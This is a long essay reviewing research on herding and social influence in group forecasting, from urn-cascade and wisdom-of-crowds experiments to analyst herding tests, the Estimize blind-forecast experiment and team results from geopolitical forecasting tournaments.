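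Questions of this kind cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If the ten engineers had only the report, their forecasts and their guesses about one another's forecasts would be the same number, so the gap would be zero and the corrected average would be as wrong as the report. Earlier herding also weakens the method. If the engineers had given the report a weight of 0.75 and knew that the others were doing the same, the minimal pivot would reduce the error variance of their average from 0.569 to only 0.405, which is still higher than the variance of sensible, uncorrected forecasts when averaged.

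## Laboratory experiments on seeing other people's answers

In a laboratory, experimenters know the right answer, control what each participant has seen, and can randomly choose who sees other people's answers, so they can separate influence from shared information. The drawback is that somebody can already answer nearly all the questions.

### Guessing in turn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, recreated the dam inspectors' situation with urns. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly picked an urn at random. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from it and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws. Correct guesses earned money. A drawn ball has its urn's majority color two times in three, so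 two matching guesses at the start should set off a cascade. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses justified one.

A run of matching guesses can come from a cascade or from several people in a row drawing the same colour. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, told the two apart by also eliciting participants' beliefs. Other experimenters used lines of up to 40 people and found that cascades usually broke soon after forming, when somebody trusted their own draw and later participants noticed.

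If anything, people in these experiments follow others too little, so they are not herding in the strict sense. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pooled data from 13 cascade experiments. The average participant went against their own draw only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded two to one, although they would have earned more by doing so as soon as the odds passed one to one.

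In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt had people take turns choosing between two answers to a question. When participants could see how many earlier people had chosen each answer, the average participant was right more often, but the majority was wrong more often. In larger online groups, the effect of early mistakes eventually disappeared on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on hard ones.

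### Seeing the group's numbers

Forecasters usually give a number instead of choosing between two options. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for numbers such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in 12 groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds they saw nothing on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and everyone's individual answers on the last two. Students earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers and nothing for agreeing with the others.

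When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the groups' averages barely improved. The truth also tended to lie nearer the edge of the groups' answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, when all twelve answers are on the same side of the truth, to 6, when the truth is in the middle of them. Groups that saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. The students also became more confident, so neither their agreement nor their confidence gave much sign of how far off they might be.

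Even the slight improvement in the averages was partly an accident of which average the students saw. Most students guessed much too low and a few guessed enormously high, so Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which extreme answers affect less. The students saw the ordinary average, which pulled their low guesses up towards the truth. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, for example, and the students' first guesses had a geometric mean of 174 and an ordinary average of 838.

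A group's average can stay equally wrong while its members become more accurate. Suppose the true value is 6 and two people guess 4 and 10. After seeing each other's answers, they change to 6.5 and 7.5. Their average is 7 both times, but the average squared error of their individual answers falls from 10 to 1.25. However, the true value, which lay between their first answers, lies outside their revised ones. Farrell (2011) reanalysed the Zurich data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and found that the students' individual answers had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". The two positions are compatible. Seeing other people's answers can help someone improve their own, but an organiser who plans to average the answers gains little and loses the spread, which would have been a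 useful warning that the average might be wrong.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in 2017 that group averages can also improve under the right conditions. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) describes their online experiment, in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Each person answered three times. The experimenters assigned 1,040 of them to networks of 40, where each person saw the average answer of the people they were linked to. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of links, while in a centralised network a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. The other 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

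| Condition | Change in spread of answers | Change in error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | −43% | −10% |
| Centralised, central person's first answer on the truth's side of the average | −42% (all centralised networks) | −43% |
| Centralised, central person's first answer on the other side | −42% (all centralised networks) | +19% |
| No contact | −3% | No significant change |

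Individual error also fell by 23% in the decentralised networks, compared with 3% among people without contact. People in the centralised networks followed the central person, whose answer was as likely to mislead as anyone else's, and the networks did not reliably improve overall. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

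### Why Zurich and the network experiment differ

Much of the apparent clash comes from how accuracy was measured. Individual answers improved in both experiments, as they did when Gürçay, Mellers and Baron let people discuss questions by computer chat (*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, 2015). Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier datasets, where each trial was one group answering one question (*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, 2024). Answers moved closer together in 90% of trials. People who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse. This was usually true even in groups whose average got worse, but in centralised networks, people in such groups did no better than chance. The most accurate quarter of participants benefited about as much as the rest.

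The group average improved by 10% in the decentralised networks and hardly at all in Zurich. Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. This may be right, but a larger experiment did not find one either. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, recruited 4,000 people in groups of 20. The average improved in 45 of the 100 groups that exchanged only numbers, which is no better than chance.

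The shape of the network cannot explain the gap. In Zurich, every student in a group saw the same information, so the groups were decentralised and should have improved.

A more promising explanation is that results depend on whether better-informed people revise less, because people who revise less pull the average towards themselves as others move. In the network experiment, people with larger initial errors made larger revisions (correlation 0.41). Part of this is unsurprising, since people who are far off also tend to be further from their neighbours and have more room to move, but the correlation was still 0.25 after allowing for that distance. Decentralised groups in which accurate people revised least also improved the most. Becker and colleagues found the same relationship across groups in their later experiment, but there it did not produce a general improvement. One possibility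 they suggest is that their questions disrupted the usual link between confidence and accuracy. If so, exchanging numbers helps a team only when its best-informed members know they are the best informed.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) describes a method that picks out the people who resist influence to improve the group's estimate. An organiser who records first and final forecasts could try this, but people also resist because they have anchored on their first number.

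The distribution of first answers also affects whether social influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model that reproduces earlier experimental results, and concluded that the effect of influence depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with influence concentrated in a few people when a few first answers were extremely high, and with influence spread evenly when the answers were roughly symmetrical. A few extreme answers can badly distort a plain average, but a person chosen at random is unlikely to have given one of them.

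### Discussing the question

The other 100 groups in Becker and colleagues' experiment had three minutes to discuss the question by typed chat. Their averages improved in 54% of cases, again no better than chance. Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups where most members' first answers lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where most lay on the other side. In the earlier data that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, the figures were 66% and 36%.

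Becker and colleagues' explanation is that a conversation works like a centralised network, because some people talk more than others. If talkative people are no better informed than the rest, they are a random draw from the group, so they will usually pull the average towards the side where most members are. The data partly support this. Groups were more likely to improve when the most talkative member's first answer was on the same side of the average as the truth, and talkativeness was almost unrelated to accuracy. A direct test of whether unequal participation strengthens the effect was inconclusive.

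Forecasts of rare events are often lopsided, with a few high estimates raising the mean well above the median. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the mean probability of a catastrophe was more than three times the median, so at least half of the respondents gave estimates below the mean. If similar people discussed the question in groups, a talkative member would usually pull the average down. This would help if the best estimate on the available evidence is below the mean and hurt if it is above, but nobody knows which is true.

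Face-to-face groups did much better in another experiment. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, then 280 groups of five discussed some of the questions for a minute each and agreed on answers. The average of all the first answers had 52% less error than the individual answers, and the average of the groups' answers was about 49% more accurate than that. Averaging the answers of only four groups, or 20 people, beat averaging thousands of individual answers.

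The error that remains after averaging 5,180 answers is mostly error that the members share, and a minute of discussion removed a good part of it. The members must have had relevant knowledge that they did not use when answering alone. According to a commentary from Delaware Public Media, groups most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together, rather than following the most confident or the most stubborn member. People's own accounts of a conversation are weak evidence of what changed their minds, but deference alone can't easily explain the size of the gain.

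This result can be reconciled with the mixed results from typed chat. Discussion may bring a modest general gain while each group's most talkative member pushes its answer in an arbitrary direction. Averaging 280 groups would then cancel the pushes and leave the gain, whereas judging groups one at a time, as Becker and colleagues did, would leave the pushes in. Group size and speaking aloud may also matter. Under either explanation, an organiser with 20 forecasters would do better to run four separate discussions and average the results than to hold one discussion with everyone.

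Other researchers have replicated the result in several settings. In *Democratic forecast*, Dezecache and colleagues (2022) extended it to forecasting and found that small groups predicted future events better than individuals and crowds did.

### Evidence that nobody mentions

Talking is useful to a team only if members mention what the others don't know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave four-person groups of students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the experimenters divided the same facts among the members so that each saw only some of the best candidate's merits. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate, although together they had all the facts. Psychologists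 call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can find the right answer only by combining what each of them knows.

Probability explains part of the failure. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time in a team of four (1 − 0.7⁴) and 97% of the time in a team of ten. The discussion therefore concentrates on what everyone already knew, and hearing it repeated may make it seem more important.

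The ten engineers from the dam example would be in this position. On average, three of their ten simulations would come up in the meeting, along with the report. If everyone then adopted the average of those four results, the team's unanimous estimate would have an error variance of 0.25. Averaging their separate forecasts without meeting gives 0.275, and pooling all eleven results gives 0.091. The meeting would achieve less than a seventh of the reduction possible with full pooling, but the engineers would probably leave feeling that they had shared their evidence.

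*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information made better decisions. It made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

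Initial disagreement helps groups find the right answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members began with different preferences succeeded more often, even when none of those preferences was right, because they talked more and focused less on what they all knew. A forecasting team whose first estimates closely agree is therefore the most likely to skip the discussion that would reveal a shared mistake. Teams could ask each member to list their evidence before anyone gives a number.

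In these experiments, participants chose between options, and the experimenters made sure that the facts favoured one of them. A team forecasting an unprecedented event can't know whether there is a hidden profile to find. If no member has decisive information that the others lack, a long discussion of what they all know does little harm beyond making them more confident.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

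Forecasting websites face the same problem with much larger groups. Metaculus, where anyone can submit probabilities on public questions, combines the submissions into a "community prediction". The site hides this prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't get too much weight. Forecasters who submit then can't anchor on it, though they may still have read the same news or the comments under the question.

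Frey and van de Rijt's experiments support the policy, since they suggest that influence does the most damage when people see earlier answers before giving their own. But anyone who arrives after the site reveals the crowd's forecast can still look at it first, and on questions that stay open for years, most forecasters may arrive that late. A stricter rule would show each person the crowd's forecast only after they had submitted their own, and would keep that first submission on record.

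There is no direct evidence that delaying the release of the crowd's forecast makes Metaculus more accurate. Comparing the crowd's forecast when it is revealed with its forecast a month later would not settle the matter, because the later forecasters also have a month's more news. A fair test would randomly choose which questions show the crowd's forecast and which hide it, and there seems to be no published test like this on Metaculus. The nearest field experiment took place on Estimize, a website for forecasts of company earnings, where the average forecast was more accurate when users could not see each other's estimates.

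Even if hiding the crowd's forecast does not improve accuracy, it lets researchers collect individual forecasts before the crowd can influence them. On a question about an unprecedented event, researchers could then measure how far people moved after seeing the crowd's forecast, though not whether they were right to move.

### Questions with known answers

Most of these experiments used questions about existing facts, with a few exceptions such as economic forecasts. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out questions that students would have had no clue about, but everyone may be that clueless about unprecedented events. Applying the results to such events therefore depends on argument rather than direct evidence.

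The argument that individuals gain from seeing other people's answers extends best to unprecedented events, because it depends mainly on arithmetic. If people move towards one another and the average stays the same, the typical member gets closer to the truth whatever the question. But if all the first answers are wrong in the same direction, the gain may be small compared with the remaining error.

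The gains in the group's average are less likely to carry over to forecasts of unprecedented events. They depended on better-informed people revising less, which required people to have some sense of how much they knew. Someone estimating the calories in a meal has seen many meals and read many labels, but forecasters of human extinction have had no feedback on that question, so their confidence may reflect temperament or professional status rather than knowledge.

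Influence also seems to do more harm on harder questions. Lorenz and colleagues found that their statistical effects were milder on easier questions, and in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments wrong majorities persisted only on difficult ones. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups easily go wrong when a question suggests a single compelling wrong answer. Participants in that study who at first said they were unsure learned more from the others than those who began with a confident wrong answer. A vivid catastrophe scenario, or a reassuring argument that nothing of the kind has ever happened, could mislead a forecasting team in the same way, and nobody would learn the right answer afterwards.

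Becker and colleagues' participants were anonymous strangers who spent four and a half minutes on a single question and earned money only for accuracy. Real teams may work together for months, with managers present and reputations to protect. Becker and colleagues expect status and group norms to concentrate influence more strongly in organisations than talkativeness did among strangers.

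## Professional economic and financial forecasters

Economists and financial analysts, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, publish forecasts for a living and usually learn within a year or two how far off they were. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of these forecasts with the outcomes. They can't see what each forecaster privately believed, so they have developed tests to try to infer it from the published numbers.

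### A test based on the direction of errors

Analysts who cover a company forecast its earnings per share, the profit it makes for each of its shares. The consensus is the average of the forecasts already published. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test for herding based on whether actual earnings fall above or below each forecast, regardless of how closely analysts agree.

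An honest analyst publishes a best estimate, so the outcome should be equally likely to land above or below it, whatever the analyst knew at the time, including the consensus. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share. One analyst's own evidence points to $1.10, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If she publishes $1.10, her forecast will be too high half the time. If she herds and publishes $1.05, it will be too high only 31% of the time. If she publishes $1.15, it will be too high 69% of the time. Economists call this anti-herding, which means moving a forecast further from the consensus than the evidence warrants.

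The calculation, which Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, explain in detail, has three steps:

1. Take all the forecasts that were above the consensus when the analysts published them, and find the share that turned out too high.
2. Take all the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that turned out too low.
3. Average the two shares. The result, S, is 0.5 if analysts are honest, lower if they herd and higher if they anti-herd.

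Step 3 protects the test against surprises that affect all analysts. In 1998, German companies earned much less than analysts expected. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86% were too high, while only 18.5% of those below it were too low. Either share alone would have been misleading, but their average was 0.523. Shared information doesn't distort S either. If ten analysts read the same report and all publish $1.10, the outcome is still as likely to be above their forecast as below it.

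Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herd, meaning that they exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in 77,279 forecasts of German companies' earnings from 1994 to 2005. Their measure, S, indicates anti-herding when it is above 0.5. It was 0.583 overall and above 0.5 in every year. S was 0.564 for companies with at most 20 analysts and 0.610 for those with more than 45, so analysts may exaggerate more when they have more rivals.

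These results can be consistent with the finding that analysts' errors are about ten times the spread between their forecasts, which some researchers interpret as strong herding. Suppose all the analysts know the same facts, which point to $1.00, and each also has a little private evidence that justifies a forecast one cent higher or lower. They anti-herd by exaggerating that evidence and publishing $0.98 or $1.02. If the company then reports $0.80, their errors are still about ten times the spread.

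The test can still go wrong if companies adjust their reported earnings to match the forecasts, because the earnings are then no longer a valid check on the forecasts. Analysts who mostly repeat the last reported figure will also look like herders, though Naujoks and colleagues checked for this habit in the German data and found no general sign of it.

### Forecasters who differ by accident

Clements (2018) raised a more serious objection in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showing that tests like this one can indicate strategic behaviour even when forecasters ignore one another. It is enough for their forecasts to differ in ways that carry no useful information about the outcome. Such noise can come from an arbitrary choice of model, a personal belief about long-run growth, or a stronger dislike of errors in one direction than in the other.

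Suppose an economist's evidence supports a forecast of 2.0% growth, which is also the consensus, but a quirk in her model leads her to publish 2.4%. The quirk is unrelated to the economy, so growth will probably be below 2.4%. If this happens often, S will rise above 0.5 and she will seem to be anti-herding. By the next quarter, the quirk has gone and she publishes 2.0%. She will then seem to be herding on another common test, which measures whether forecasters revise towards the earlier consensus.

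Clements ran versions of both tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, using about 150 people who had each made at least ten forecasts. The revision test indicated herding for about 60% of the inflation forecasters and almost never indicated anti-herding. The test based on errors indicated anti-herding for about half of them. A third test, which noise does not affect, rejected independence for relatively few people. Clements concluded that the economists' forecasts differed mainly because of noise, or because the economists saw only imprecise signals of the state of the economy.

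The objection weakens claims about motives more than claims about accuracy. Clements counts as noise anything in a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate, including too much weight on private information, so an analyst who exaggerates to get attention is also noisy in this sense. An S of 0.583 still means that individual forecasts were too far from the consensus, but it doesn't show whether the analysts intended this.

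The objection may also explain why the published evidence conflicts. Clements lists 20 studies of herding among economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven that report herding date from 2003 or earlier, and nine of the ten that report anti-herding date from 2009 or later. Forecasters may have changed, but a change of method probably explains much of the shift. Bernhardt and colleagues published their test between the two periods, and several of the later studies used it.

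### Exchange rates, share prices and economic growth

In the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied these tests to monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar between 1995 and 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. The revision test suggested herding in 86% of cases when they assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, but in 44% when they used an earlier consensus that forecasters could certainly have seen.

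Clements's analysis predicts a drop of this kind. A forecaster who gets news early will differ from the others until the news is public, then appear to rejoin them, which looks like imitation if a researcher wrongly assumes that the forecaster had seen the others' latest numbers. Using the earlier consensus avoids this mistake but could miss real herding by forecasters who follow their colleagues' views from week to week. The true share could lie between the two figures, or below both if noise accounts for much of the 44%.

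The test based on errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and mostly anti-herding in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views and noise. They also found that market volatility and uncertainty about economic policy had little effect on how forecasters behaved, although in theory people follow others more when they are unsure.

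Other researchers do find herding among analysts, especially in judgments other than earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim's *Do Analysts Herd?* (2010) studied recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and give less weight to recommendations close to the consensus. *Analyst herding—whether, why, and when?* (Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues, 2023) found herding in forecasts of British share prices from 2008 to 2020. Even for earnings, *Who Herds?* (Huang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2016) estimated that more than 60% of analysts herd towards the consensus.

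Some of this movement may be justified. When a bank lends to a company, its analysts may learn things that other analysts don't. Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan found in *Balancing Act* that the other analysts then move their forecasts towards those of the bank's analysts and become more accurate. This is herding in the strict sense only if they move further than the bank analysts' extra information justifies.

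The best-known argument that herding has damaged a group's forecasts concerns the Blue Chip panel, a group of professional forecasters whose predictions for the US economy appear in a newsletter. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, compared the panel's disagreement about economic growth with its accuracy from the late 1970s to 2011. They relied on an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

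squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts around their average

If the economy becomes easier to predict, forecasters' disagreement and error should both fall. If forecasters copy one another without getting better individually, disagreement falls but the error of the average forecast rises. Ferderer and Freedman found that the variance of forecasts fell by more than 70%, while the average forecast for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate.

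They suggest several causes. Computer models made it easier for forecasters to share methods, and economists' theories had converged. One firm openly shared its model and encouraged others to start from the Blue Chip consensus, then won the panel's annual accuracy award twice in three years. The award also lost value because its $5,000 prize never rose with inflation and the press covered it less, which would give forecasters less reason to stand out.

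Ferderer and Freedman admit that this evidence on causes is largely anecdotal. Their data also end soon after the 2008 recession, which forecasters almost everywhere missed. A shock of that size makes errors at the end of the data large even if no forecaster copied another. Forecasts 18 months ahead have little predictive power even in normal times, so changes in their accuracy depend heavily on how surprising economic events were. The decline in disagreement is well established, but copying is only one possible explanation. Economists who separately adopt the same model will also agree, and Ferderer and Freedman count that as herding. Earlier studies of the same panel found that its members tended to avoid the consensus. Those studies mostly used forecasts about 12 months ahead from before the mid-1990s.

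### The Estimize experiment

These studies all infer influence from patterns in published forecasts. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, could observe part of that influence directly on Estimize, a site where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings. About a third of the users in their sample were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in information technology. The site recorded which pages each user opened, including a page for each company that showed its past earnings, the current average forecast and every individual forecast.

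Da and Huang examined 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. Users typically made about 36% of the forecasts after viewing the company's page for at least five seconds. These forecasts were more accurate than the others by about 0.7 cents a share on average, or 0.3 cents after allowing for differences between individual users.

The average forecast was less accurate when more users had looked at other users' forecasts before making their own. Da and Huang estimate that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large effect given that its median error was 3 cents. For each announcement, they also averaged the forecasts made with and without looking separately, and the average of those made without looking was closer to the truth 59% of the time. This was probably partly because the group who had not looked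 was usually larger.

These users were not herding in the strict sense. Da and Huang's regression implies that those who had not looked gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate. Those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times that weight, so they still followed the others too little for their own good. (Noise could inflate both figures, as Clements's objection implies.)

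A model in Da and Huang (2015), an earlier draft, helps explain how individual forecasts can improve while their average gets worse. Suppose three people forecast in turn, each with independent evidence that has an error variance of 1. The second and third each publish a number halfway between their own estimate and the average of the earlier forecasts. The average error variance of the three forecasts falls from 1 to 0.64. But the error variance of their average rises from 0.33 to 0.46, because the first person's evidence influences all three forecasts and gets 62.5% of the weight in the average, compared with 21% for the second person's and 17% for the third's. This happens even though neither later forecaster gives the earlier forecasts more weight than the evidence behind them deserves.

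People who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, for example because they know less about the company. In 2015, Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts and the average of those forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own. These "blind" users could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything.

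The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, by about 0.2 cents, but their average was closer to the truth for 62 of the 103 earnings announcements. If the two averages were equally accurate, the blind one would be closer for 62 or more announcements about once in 40 tries, so the result is good but not overwhelming evidence. Da and Huang report a much smaller probability, which a simple count of the announcements doesn't support.

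In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made a blind forecast, then saw the others' forecasts and could revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones for ten companies, lost for two and tied for one. The differences were mostly tiny, as these examples show:

| Company | Number of users | Error of the blind average (cents) | Error of the revised average (cents) |
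|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 133 | 7.44 | 7.45 |
| Facebook | 91 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Ford | 24 | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| Goldman Sachs | 17 | 166.82 | 168.12 |
| Gilead | 58 | 53.41 | 50.47 |

The loss on Gilead almost exactly cancels the net gain on the other 12 companies. The pilot shows that blind averages win more often, but not that they have smaller errors overall. For most companies, users' shared error was far larger than any error that hiding the forecasts could remove. The 17 people who forecast Goldman Sachs's earnings were too low by about $1.67 on average before they had seen one another's numbers.

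Da and Huang's experiment convinced Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. For the same 1,641 companies, Estimize's average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time after the change. Other things may also have changed, but the improvement also appeared when Da and Huang compared averages made from similar numbers of forecasts. It was smallest where more than 30 people had made forecasts.

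Da and Huang also used the page-view data to rank users by influence, based on how often others viewed their forecasts, with more weight given to views by people who were themselves widely viewed. The most influential users were no more accurate than the rest. When influential users' forecasts were on the page, other users gave less weight to their own information, and early mistakes by influential users tended to persist in the final average.

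### What changes when no outcome arrives

The tests in this section need many outcomes. S also fails for probabilities of rare events, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Suppose an honest forecaster says 5% on some questions and 1% on others, with the consensus at 3% on all of them. The 5% forecasts are "too high" 95% of the time, and the 1% forecasts are "too low" 1% of the time. S is then 0.48, so the forecaster appears to herd slightly.

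A test that compares average errors instead would avoid this problem, but it would need a very long record. If a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance but herds to 4%, it would take about 1,900 independent questions for the difference to exceed two standard errors. A group of stock analysts can make that many forecasts in a few years, but a panel on human extinction has only one question and may never see it resolved.

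Frequent feedback probably also kept the forecasts in these studies close to reality. Companies announce earnings four times a year, so Estimize users could learn how reliable their own information was. Even its blind users had the Wall Street consensus, which limited how far an uninformed person could stray. For an unprecedented event, the nearest equivalent to that consensus would be an earlier panel's estimate, which no outcome has ever tested.

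Professional forecasters' careers depend on their forecasts, which affects how far they stray from the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts with more experience and a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts, and that bold forecasts were more accurate. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding among analysts who have just changed employer. Forecasters benefit from standing out when the outcome proves them right. If a question will not resolve during anyone's career, they can be rewarded only for how their forecast looks to colleagues, funders or the press today. That could favour a respectable number near the consensus or an alarming one far from it, so the anti-herding that researchers found among stock analysts is a poor guide to how panels forecasting unprecedented events will behave.

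## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments with teams

Stock analysts and economists choose whose forecasts to read, so researchers struggle to tell whether these forecasters agree because they influenced one another or because they saw the same news. In a series of tournaments on world affairs from 2011 to 2015, researchers decided, mostly at random, whose forecasts thousands of people could read. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments and asked hundreds of questions with fixed deadlines, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities.

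The Good Judgment Project, a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. According to Tetlock and colleagues, it beat the simple average of the crowd by training its forecasters, setting up teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and refining the statistical methods used to combine forecasts. Because the project tested training and teams by random assignment, its records are the best available evidence on how contact between forecasters affects their forecasts of real political events.

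### Working alone, seeing the crowd or joining a team

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. They received a flat payment regardless of accuracy, but a leaderboard displayed the best Brier scores.

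In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to one of four arrangements:

- Some worked alone and saw nobody else's forecasts.
- Some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts.
- Some joined teams of up to 25 people, who could exchange news articles, reasons, criticism and forecasts on a website.
- Some traded in a prediction market, which Mellers and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

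Within each arrangement, some people also took a 45-minute training module. The more effective version, probability training, taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the project limited teams to 15 members and dropped the arrangement in which people saw only the crowd's forecasts. It also put the first year's 60 best performers into five teams of superforecasters.

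Because the project assigned people at random, any systematic difference between solo forecasters who saw the crowd's numbers and those who did not must come from seeing the numbers. Unlike both of these groups, team members could talk to one another, had extra instruction in judging evidence and criticising one another constructively, and had a team score to protect. Any gain from teams therefore reflects the combined effect of these differences.

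The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the doubled scale, on which a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Year and training | Contact | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Saw the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
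| Year 1, probability training | Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| | Saw the crowd | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| | Team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, probability training | Alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| | Team | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Over the first year, people who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't, and team members were more accurate than either. The crowd's forecasts helped people without training very little. Teams had no advantage over the crowd's forecasts in the first week, but by the last week their error was 29% lower than that of people working alone.

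This timing suggests that the teams were pooling evidence, since teammates have mostly read the same news when a question opens and come across different information as the weeks pass. Team members who commented more were also more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters probably comment more and also work harder on their forecasts. The timing doesn't rule out imitation, because copying a well-informed teammate also improves accuracy more as that teammate learns more.

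Mellers and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results "strongly disconfirm" the expectations of people who favour independent forecasts. The scores in the table are for individuals, and the usual case for independence concerns the group's average. In the Zurich experiment and on Estimize, seeing other people's numbers made individuals more accurate, while the group's average barely improved or got worse. The table's scores are compatible with the same pattern.

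Teams also improved calibration, but less clearly. In the first year only training had a reported effect on it, and in the second year both training and teams did. Teams improved resolution more, and did so in both years. All the groups were somewhat overconfident, mostly because people did not revisit old forecasts. Forecasts made with 100% certainty were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

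One question from the first year shows how a reasonable shared view can hurt a whole team's scores. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone, at 1.44 against 1.31, which correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The teams had not necessarily made a mistake, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But their members all scored badly together, so averaging forecasts within a team could not have reduced the loss.

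### Choosing easy questions and late dates

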